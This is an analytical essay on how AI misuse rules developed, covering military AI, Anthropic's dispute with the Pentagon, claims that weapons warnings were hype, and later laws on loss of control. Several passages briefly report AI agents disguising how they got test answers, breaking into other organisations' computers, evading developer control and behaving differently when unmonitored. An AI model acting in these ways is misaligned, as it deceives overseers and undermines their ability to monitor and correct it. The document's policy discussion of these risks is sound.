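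Their main example was Israel's use of three AI systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, in the war in Gaza. They wrote that these systems relied on personal data, made errors, and contributed to many civilian deaths. They acknowledged that none of the three is a foundation model, but cited them as a precedent because companies were by then offering general-purpose models for similar work. One defence contractor advertised a system that writes targeting reports from public sources, which are notoriously unreliable. Microsoft had suggested that the image generator DALL-E could help train the Pentagon's battlefield systems.

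Khlaaf and colleagues traced the gap to two choices. President Biden's order set a reporting threshold that almost no model had reached, so it did not cover the models that armed forces were using. Officials also treated knowledge of pathogens as the dangerous content in a model, although personal data can be dangerous too. A model trained on people's posts, photographs and movements can help an army or police force identify and find them. Agencies can also train models on data that they buy from brokers but would otherwise need a warrant to collect.

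They put five considerations to policymakers:

- treat personal information in training data as a security risk
- require developers to document where the data and labour behind any military AI came from
- find out whether armed forces can build their own models without commercial ones
- limit the flow of citizens' personal data, and extend the limits to models trained on it
- protect people from governments that use such models to avoid legal process

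The criticism of the order is partly fair. Officials had not forgotten military and intelligence uses, which the order left to a separate national security memorandum, but the rules that the public debated dealt with what private developers might release. A lower threshold would not have changed much, because a company's report on its tests does not limit how an army uses the model. *Mind the Gap* also does not measure how much the focus on CBRN weapons reduced attention to military AI. Governments have long been reluctant to accept limits on their own forces, and might have resisted them whatever the white papers said about viruses.

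Some of the paper's technical claims are too strong. Khlaaf and colleagues called the debate over releasing weights futile because attackers can extract a model's data and parameters by querying it. The work they cite on commercial language models recovered only part of a model, far less than a working copy would require.

Their third consideration also has a drawback they did not discuss. If armed forces built their own models, they would no longer depend on outside suppliers who might refuse a particular use, as one supplier did in 2026.

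### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That September, the department insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". This account comes from Anthropic's later court filing, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

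Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, demanded that Anthropic remove these limits too. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* reports that he set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on 27 February 2026 and threatened to use national security powers against the company. Amodei refused the day before the deadline. He said in a statement that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making such systems more reliable. That objection could disappear if the technology improved, but he objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle, as incompatible with democratic values.

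On 27 February Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to the company's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). Formal notices followed in March under two laws. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department.

The courts have split. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government, and had no articulable basis for thinking it would sabotage its model. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the department could reasonably fear that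 the company would block functions the military considered necessary and authorised. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns what a supplier does, not why.

The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court's record since 2018 made a rehearing likely.

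Both sides can appeal to a fear of concentrated power. A company that decides which lawful tasks an army's software will perform has influence that no voter gave it, and a rival company might use the same influence for worse reasons. Anthropic partly agreed, saying that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. On the other side, a ruler would need automated weapons and mass surveillance to do without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. If the majority's reading stands, officials can treat a supplier that openly declines such work much like one that might sabotage it.

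The 2023 misuse rules would have done little to restrain the Pentagon. A check on customers' identities would have approved it, and no threshold covered a government that asked for fewer restrictions. A supplier's refusal is also a weak safeguard, since the Pentagon can buy from a company that agrees. A law on surveillance and autonomous weapons would bind the Pentagon and every supplier.

### Limiting both dangers

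The strongest reply to all these critics is that most ways to counter concentrated power also spread dangerous abilities. If a model can help someone start an epidemic, giving it to everyone to restrain the powerful also gives it to the few who would start one. The evidence that existing open models pose this danger is weak, but the reply is about future models, as is the fear of coups.

The conflict between guarding against terrorists and preventing a seizure of power is less severe than it sounds. The danger from terrorists grows with the number of people who have access to AI, while the danger of a seizure of power depends largely on how many independent institutions have comparable systems and could resist. Extending such systems from one institution to ten would add far fewer people than a public release.

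An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that each institution with a top model has a 1% chance a year of trying to seize power, and that each of the others has a 50% chance of stopping it. Suppose also that each institution gives 1,000 people access to its model, and that one in a million people with access would attempt a biological attack.

| Who has the model | Chance a year of a successful seizure | Expected attackers |
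|---|---|---|
| 1 institution | 1% | 0.001 |
| 2 institutions | 1% | 0.002 |
| 5 institutions | 0.3% | 0.005 |
| 10 institutions | 0.02% | 0.01 |
| 100 million members of the public | Not estimated | 100 |

With five institutions, for example, there is a 5% chance of an attempt, and it succeeds only if all four others fail to stop it (5% × 0.5^4 ≈ 0.3%). Going from one institution to two doesn't help, because it doubles the chance of an attempt and halves the chance that an attempt succeeds. The benefit depends on the institutions being independent. Ten companies that answer to one president, or that all build on the same secretly disloyal model, may be little better than one.

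Several proposals fit this middle ground. Davidson and his co-authors would share the strongest systems among several institutions without publishing them. Seger and colleagues wanted an independent body to decide who may examine a closed model, which would widen access without a public release. Anderljung and colleagues had asked for whistleblower protection and outside audits, which expose a dishonest company without giving the public its model. Howard's proposal to protect sensitive infrastructure also avoids the conflict, because measures such as DNA screening hinder attackers without giving anyone more control of AI.

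Sharing a model increases the risk of theft even among trusted institutions, since each additional holder is another place from which to steal the weights. If each holder had a 1% chance a year of losing them, ten holders would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one theft a year (1 − 0.99^10), and a stolen model could reach the people the restrictions were meant to keep out. How widely a model can safely be shared therefore depends partly on how well each holder protects its weights, and the misuse proposals of 2023 did call for companies to provide that protection.

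## Were the weapons warnings hype that served the leading labs?

The weapons warnings served the leading AI companies in some ways, but that doesn't make them false. The companies' lobbying doesn't fit well with the idea that they raised the alarm to shut out competitors. Critics were right that companies asked people to trust evidence they could not inspect. It is unknown whether the warnings drew lawmakers' attention away from other problems, because the best experiment on distraction tested members of the public, not lawmakers.

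People often treat three separate accusations as one: that the warnings were false or exaggerated, that they invited rules only the biggest companies could meet, and that they drew attention from harms AI was already causing. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, an accurate warning about pandemics could still keep lawmakers from taking up a bill on biased hiring software, and a mistaken warning could lead to rules that cost the company that issued it a lot of money.

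### Who made the accusations

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) argued that the warnings were exaggerated in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They compared chatbots to Magic 8 Balls, the toy that gives a stock answer to any question, and wrote that language models understand nothing and cannot reason. They called many AI publications "junk science" that outsiders could not reproduce because companies kept their data secret.

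In March 2023, DAIR founder Timnit Gebru, Bender and two other researchers responded to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. In a statement published by DAIR (2023), they accused the letter's signatories of "fearmongering and AI hype" and of ignoring exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power.

Neither text discusses biological weapons. Both mainly attack the idea of a machine that might destroy humanity. Bender and Hanna also mocked the companies' July 2023 promises to curb "the most significant sources of AI risks" as a hint at the apocalypse. The White House fact sheet, however, had applied nearly the same words to biosecurity and cybersecurity. The most direct attack on the weapons emphasis came a year later from Khlaaf and colleagues, who called the CBRN scenarios hypothetical. They left open whether people had ignored military uses of AI to weaken regulation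 or had not considered them.

Critics who otherwise disagreed argued that the proposed rules would serve the leading labs. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench existing monopolies. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng were defending open models. In October 2023 LeCun publicly accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture their regulators, and Ng said that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source software.

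The charge that the warnings were a distraction had the most supporters. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners, including Amnesty International and the American union federation AFL-CIO, wrote to Rishi Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, quotes their letter, which described the harms of AI as "being fired from your job by algorithm, or unfairly profiled for a loan". The signatories objected to the summit's subject and its guest list, since the companies that built the systems would help shape the rules while few of the people affected could attend.

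| Critics | Main accusations | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and Hanna | Exaggeration, distraction | Policy based on research into existing harms |
| Gebru and her co-authors at DAIR | Exaggeration, distraction | Compulsory disclosure of training data and model designs, and companies accountable for what their products generate |
| Amba Kak, AI Now Institute | Distraction, power in few hands | Independent tests with legal consequences |
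| Signatories of the summit letter | Distraction, exclusion | An equal say for workers and affected communities |
| Raji | Rules that favour incumbents, distraction | Attention to bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy |
| Ng and LeCun | Exaggeration, rules that favour incumbents | Fewer restrictions on developing and sharing models |

The critics wanted incompatible things from regulators. Ng and LeCun feared too much regulation, while Kak, who ran AI Now, feared too little. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, delivered to ministers and company executives at Bletchley, Kak (2023) welcomed the companies' agreement to testing before release but called it fragile until legislators put it into law. She said that nobody should release a system widely without showing that its risks had been dealt with. A law like that would have burdened the developers of open models whom Ng and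 LeCun wanted to protect. Some organisations supported both groups of critics. Mozilla, for example, signed the letter to Sunak and published the joint statement in defence of open models the next day.

They also disagreed about the technology. Bender and Hanna thought language models were too crude to threaten humanity, while Khlaaf and colleagues thought the personal data in the models already made them useful for choosing military targets.

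Some of the people who called existential risk a distraction worked for AI companies. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said current problems deserved full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. Meta was giving away its models' weights at the time and clearly stood to benefit from less discussion of the possible dangers of doing so.

### Were the warnings exaggerated?

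The critics were largely right about the weakness of the evidence in 2023, because the public could not check Anthropic's study and the MIT classroom exercise had no comparison group. Bender and Hanna objected to research that uses "evaluation methods that do not measure what they purport to measure". They were writing about other papers, but their criticism fits the MIT exercise well.

The critics' judgement of what the models could do has held up less well. Within two years a model outscored most virologists on a written test, and in 2026 one took over a simulated company network by itself. But novices in a real laboratory gained little from such models, so the strongest version of the biological warning remains unproven.

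The companies certainly had reasons to exaggerate. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) listed several. Talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful, attracts investors and staff, and puts executives at the centre of policy discussions. It also lets a company call for regulation of some future machine while avoiding questions about copyright, privacy and pay. Peta Masters of King's College London similarly worried after the summit that the leading developers had an interest in mystifying non-specialists and in overclaiming (King's College London, *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

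Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubted that warnings had driven the boom. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, after 2022, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. They also noted that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products. Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, has an interest in defending the warnings.

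The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks, because a cigarette company that admitted the danger would have been condemning its current product. AI companies mostly warned about later models and said that present ones were safe enough to sell, which suited them. OpenAI's biology trial in January 2024 fitted the same pattern. Its finding of no significant uplift reassured people about GPT-4 while the company went on preparing for more dangerous successors.

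A motive to exaggerate makes a warning weaker evidence, but it does not make the warning false. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. A disinterested expert would warn you 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. If she warns you, the chance that the danger is real rises to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 67%.

A company that profits from alarm might warn you 90% of the time if a danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. If you had put the chance that the danger was real at 20%, the warning should raise it only to about 27%. So someone who discovers that a warning was self-interested should go back to roughly what they believed before they heard it and look for better evidence. The company's self-interest is no reason to conclude that the danger is imaginary.

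Some people gave similar warnings with less to gain. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly to criticise the technology companies freely, and Yoshua Bengio was a university professor. But both were more worried about losing control of AI than about novices using chatbots to make weapons. Casagrande knew more about biological weapons than either, but his consultancy earned money by testing models for AI companies. Independent trials mattered because the people best able to judge the biological danger in 2023 often worked for the companies or for foundations concerned about it.

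### Open Philanthropy's money in Washington

Much of the evidence for the claim that the warnings served the leading companies came from *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation Politico published in October 2023. It examined Open Philanthropy, the foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays technology specialists to work in government and think tanks. More than a dozen AI fellows held such posts by the time of the article. Senator Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who with Josh Hawley had proposed licensing, had a Horizon fellow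 who came directly from OpenAI.

The foundation also gave RAND $5.5 million for research on advanced AI in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants as he saw fit. In September he joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. In April a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, emailed a detailed licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked recipients not to post it publicly online. RAND confirmed the email and said the document was not yet final.

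Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy also had close ties to the companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. The foundation's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. The foundation had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

Politico and the critics it quoted inferred that this network was pushing Congress to focus on distant catastrophes at the expense of rules that would "tie the hands of tech firms". Politico did not show that a fellow had changed a bill on a funder's behalf, or that OpenAI or Anthropic had asked for any of the placements. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, described the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress". That overstates what Politico reported, since the money came from a foundation with links to the industry. But the conflict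 of interest was serious enough to disclose, as David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, argued.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, denied that money motivated the foundation or its grantees, and said that many grantees did not share its concern about catastrophes. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into his charitable work. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme neither pursued particular policies nor screened applicants for their beliefs. The claim about screening is harder to accept because an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said the foundation valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview.

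Senator Todd Young's spokesperson said the senator's biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide on the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on a semiconductor law. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had also helped to write President Biden's executive order. That is better evidence of influence than the placement of fellows, though RAND's advice could have been sound. RAND's own research suggests that the money did not buy alarming results. In January 2024, eight months after the biosecurity grant, RAND published a trial in which the attack plans written by teams with a chatbot were no better than those written by teams without one.

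#### Would licensing have protected the incumbents?

Levine told Politico that rules on frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic in particular, which would help start-ups building less dangerous systems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought the rules would favor the companies already in the lead.

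Both effects are possible, depending on the competitor. Suppose the rules cost $5 million a year to obey and apply only to companies that spend at least $100 million on training. A start-up spending $2 million pays nothing, and Levine is right about that company. But a challenger spending $100 million pays 5% of its training budget, while an incumbent spending $1 billion pays 0.5%. The rules spare small companies until they come close to competing with the leaders. A licence that officials could refuse would be a bigger obstacle than a fixed cost, because no amount of money would guarantee one.

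Licensing could therefore have helped incumbents even if nobody designed it to. But the leading companies became much stronger without it. Kak gave a more plausible cause of their strength when she told the summit that a few firms had gathered most of the data, computing power, talent and capital. Those advantages didn't depend on anyone believing that AI could be used to start a pandemic.

### What the labs lobbied for

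Two cynical explanations of the warnings predict different behaviour. A company that wanted rules to keep out rivals would ask for binding regulation and support it when a bill appeared, while one that only wanted to seem responsible would praise regulation in general but oppose particular bills.

| Company | What its leaders said in 2023 | What it did about binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman signed the extinction statement and urged Congress to license advanced AI | Opposed SB 1047 in 2024; asked the White House in 2025 for relief from state AI laws; lobbied against a stronger New York law, according to its sponsor |
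| Anthropic | Amodei warned senators about biological weapons and asked for compulsory safety tests; its co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing | Asked for changes to SB 1047, then thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs; endorsed SB 53, a narrower Californian law, in 2025 |
| Google | Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, signed the extinction statement | Opposed SB 1047 |
| Meta | Its leaders did not sign the statement | Opposed SB 1047 |

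OpenAI's record fits the second explanation better. Before Altman asked Congress to introduce licensing, the company had asked European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, which a company hoping to use safety rules against its rivals might have been expected to accept.

This isn't conclusive. OpenAI may have sincerely preferred one federal regulator to a patchwork of state laws, or it may have wanted a federal licence on terms that suited it. Congress never tested its position, because no licensing bill reached a vote. Still, its chief executive had told Congress that regulation was needed, and by 2025 the company had gone on to oppose or try to weaken several specific rules. That is a fair reason to discount its general statements of support.

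Anthropic fits neither explanation well. In June 2023 Clark said that licensing "looks like picking winners", much the same objection Raji made four months later. The company later gave qualified support to a bill that would have bound it, and full support to a milder one. A reputation for safety helps Anthropic sell its products, so this could still be self-interest, but of a kind that led the company to accept obligations.

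Google and Meta both opposed SB 1047, although their leaders had taken different positions on the risk of extinction. Most of the companies resisted the bill, whether or not they had warned the public, so leaders' statements about catastrophe in 2023 were a poor guide to how their companies would lobby.

### Did the warnings distract from present harms?

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied to a *Nature* editorial that had called for an end to "doomsday" talk, arguing that people should care about both present and future risks. That is easy for a philosopher to say but harder for a legislature to do, because its time is limited. Venkatasubramanian told Politico that Congress would give AI "one shot" and then move on.

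#### The survey experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most careful test so far of whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

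One group of participants read five news headlines, with their opening text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content more than in tone. All four groups then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

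The table shows the estimated effect of reading the existential headlines. Hoes and Gilardi measured capability in February and likelihood and impact in May, then measured all three again in June.

| What people rated | Scale | First result | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
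| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and, in most comparisons, slightly more worried about immediate harms too. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and thought immediate harm was more likely.

The drop of 0.42 in May is the only result that supports the critics. It was clearly significant on its own but just missed the usual threshold after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). The correction makes it harder to find that warnings distract, just as a similar one in OpenAI's biology trial made it harder to find that a chatbot was dangerous. Repeating the experiment is a better way to settle the question, and the larger one in June found no drop. Based on the published figures, its 95% interval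 runs from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with an effect as large as May's. A simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which is too small to worry about.

The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses, but they can't show how years of such coverage would affect people. They also tested stories about existential threats in general, so a vivid warning about an engineered virus might have a different effect.

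The survey findings are least informative about lawmakers. A survey respondent can give both kinds of harm the highest score, but a senator with one aide working on AI has to divide that aide's time, and a week spent on a biosecurity hearing can't also go to hiring software. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the findings are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

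#### What governments did

The summit at Bletchley Park is the clearest case of displacement, because the British hosts deliberately left bias and mass automation off the main agenda, but even there the effect was limited. According to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*, Jack Stilgoe, a University College London professor who had often criticised the focus on existential risk, was "pleasantly surprised" by the range of risks in the final declaration. Elena Simperl of King's College London was less satisfied, objecting in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration* to the continued emphasis on frontier models when systems from the previous ten years were already doing harm.

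Government action gives the charge less support. President Biden's order dealt with discrimination, workers and privacy as well as weapons. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which addressed a current problem rather than biological weapons. The act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

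Swoboda and colleagues cite similar examples, steady or growing public interest in AI ethics, and continued funding for organisations that work on it. They concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a takeover. Their evidence cannot show what would have happened without the warnings. Congress might have passed a law against algorithmic discrimination if senators had heard less about pandemics, or it might have done nothing, as it had before ChatGPT. Partisan disagreement about discrimination was already an obstacle.

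*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called fears of extinction exaggerated and warned policymakers not to let them distract from nearer problems. The committee's list of near-term risks included cyberattacks. The 2023 proposals emphasized both biology and hacking, and by the committee's standard the warnings about hacking concerned a present danger rather than a speculative one.

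Some people who worked on catastrophic risk shared the critics' worry. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who led a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, welcomed the Bletchley Declaration but wrote that attention to frontier models "must not detract from the crucial work of addressing these concrete harms" (Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*). Bristow and colleagues suggested preventing this by making separate teams within a government responsible for different concerns. That could protect discrimination work at an agency that can hire more staff, but it would help much less in Congress, where every kind of AI bill depends on the same few committees and limited voting days.

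## Did rules built on misuse later widen to other risks?

By early 2026, rules on frontier AI in Europe, California and New York covered loss of control. US federal policy instead narrowed to weapons and hacking in 2025, and the order that President Trump signed in June 2026 defined the models it covered by hacking ability alone. Loss of control returned to federal policy that autumn, after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. The break-ins explain its return better than the earlier weapons rules do.

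In 2023 Amodei told senators that rules for near-term dangers would serve as practice for more distant ones. If he was right, agencies set up to test for weapons risks would later have tested for other dangers, and lawmakers would have added to the lists of risks their rules covered.

| Measure | Weapons and hacking | Loss of control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework of four US senators, April 2024 | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats | Left out | Proposal only |
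| Repeal of Executive Order 14110, January 2025 | Reporting duties ended | Reporting duties ended | – |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | CBRN and hacking | Included | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the AI Act |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | CBRN help; cyberattacks by unsupervised models | Included | Law |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | Same as California | Same as California | Law from January 2027 |
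| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Hacking only | Left out | Voluntary for companies |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Hacking, biological and chemical threats | Alignment and unintended hacking | Voluntary |

### Europe, California and New York

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers of the most powerful models can comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

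The code's requirements on present harms are weaker. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that early drafts also listed infringements of fundamental rights among the named risks. The final version puts them in an appendix of broader risk types, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes as the starting point for each company's own list. A company can therefore conclude that its model poses no serious risk of discrimination and assess that risk no further, but it must still assess loss of control.

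The code is poor evidence for Amodei's theory, because Europe did not start with weapons. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a product safety law, with fundamental rights among its main concerns, and added rules for general-purpose models later. By 2025 it was citing chemical and biological weapons and loss of control as its examples of risks from such models, according to ASIS International. Europe and the United States started with different worries but arrived at similar lists, perhaps because they consulted many of the same experts. Bengio, for instance, chaired one of the groups that drafted the code.

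California is a better test. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom appointed a working group, and its report led to SB 53, which he signed in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, because a frontier model does one of these things:

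- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human supervision
- evades the control of its developer or user

President Biden's order had also named CBRN weapons, hacking and evading human control, but SB 53 gives more weight to autonomous systems. Its hacking clause applies only when the model acts without meaningful supervision. The clause does not seem to cover a criminal who directs a model step by step, as the man behind the Mexican thefts did.

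SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally, which most of the 2023 proposals did not. Large developers must publish how they will manage the risk that such a model gets around their oversight, and must send the state a summary of their assessments, usually every three months.

SB 53's duties are lighter than SB 1047's. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and described it as a light-touch approach that relies on transparency. The bill requires developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but it has no equivalent of SB 1047's shutdown duty and sets no level of danger at which they must stop.

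The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how little the law may require. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but all but one of the categories require death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents disguised how they had obtained their answers in a test of hacking, not of deception. Lawyers could dispute whether this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Even if a report were filed, the public might not hear about it, since the law exempts these reports from public records requests.

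SB 53 gives some support to the idea that rules on misuse lead to rules on other risks. California's legislators used a list of dangers like the one in Biden's order, and the same threshold of 10^26 computing operations, eight months after President Trump had repealed the order. But the order had included loss of control from the beginning, so California kept a danger that the federal government had dropped, rather than adding a new one.

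New York amended its frontier AI law to match California's more closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators would amend it, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result as a substantial overhaul. The original act set the threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended law uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, so it also covers smaller disasters.

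Companies' own rules widened to cover automated AI research, but some other risks were dropped or downgraded. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, had a threshold for models that could speed up AI research. Anthropic added one later that year. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced "model autonomy", one of its four original categories, with AI self-improvement. These thresholds are partly about control, since people would struggle to supervise such research. But OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category and moved self-replication to a list of subjects for further research, and Anthropic dropped its threshold for self-replication. The companies had come to see automated research as the more pressing danger, and concern about biological weapons would not have led them to that view.

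### Washington and London

Congress came closest to following Amodei's advice in April 2024, when a bipartisan group of senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, published a framework for overseeing the largest models. It proposed requiring developers to get a licence before release, and it covered only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. It left out loss of control, although Biden's order had named it six months earlier.

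The framework never became law, but it is the clearest example of lawmakers accepting the weapons argument without going on to address other risks. The senators may have thought that a short list of risks stood a better chance of passing. Whatever their reason, they had heard that AI could help terrorists, and they wrote a proposal about terrorists and hostile states. An agency with those powers might have added tests for deception later, but the framework gave it no reason to do so.

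President Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told officials to end Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). The repeal ended the duties to report on weapons, hacking and self-replication together, so listing weapons first protected none of them.

The DNA screening requirement for federally funded researchers, the most practical part of the order's plans, had been due to take effect in spring 2025. According to Transformer, Trump called for a revised version by August 2025 that would also have covered privately funded researchers. More than a year after that deadline, the new policy had not appeared. In February 2026, when no federal rule required anyone to screen, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening compulsory.

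The White House also lost its biosecurity specialists. *The Washington Post* interviewed former officials about what happened to President Biden's White House biosecurity team, in a report that *The Philadelphia Inquirer* also ran as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*. They said that at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. The people who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance and an Air Force doctor. The White House said that the old screening policy was inadequate and that it had been working on a better one for over a year. Officials showed more interest in biological risks in 2026, when OpenAI briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on them.

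In 2025 Britain and the United States renamed the AI institutes they had set up around the Bletchley summit. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons.

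After both institutes were renamed, the British one kept testing models for sabotage and attempts to manipulate people, so its work on loss of control continued even though its new name suggested otherwise. It is the best example of an institution that began with misuse high on its agenda and grew to cover much more. Its American counterpart lost influence in 2026, when President Trump decided that the government should examine models before release but gave the main decision to the National Security Agency (NSA).

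### An order about hacking

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA then decides which models are good enough at it to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. It does not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

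A model that was very good at virology or at deceiving its overseers, but only average at hacking, would therefore not be covered. This may exclude few models, since hacking ability has grown along with general programming skill. The narrow definition has more effect on what reviewers look for. Officials with 30 days and a hacking benchmark are unlikely to check whether the model behaves differently when there are no signs of monitoring.

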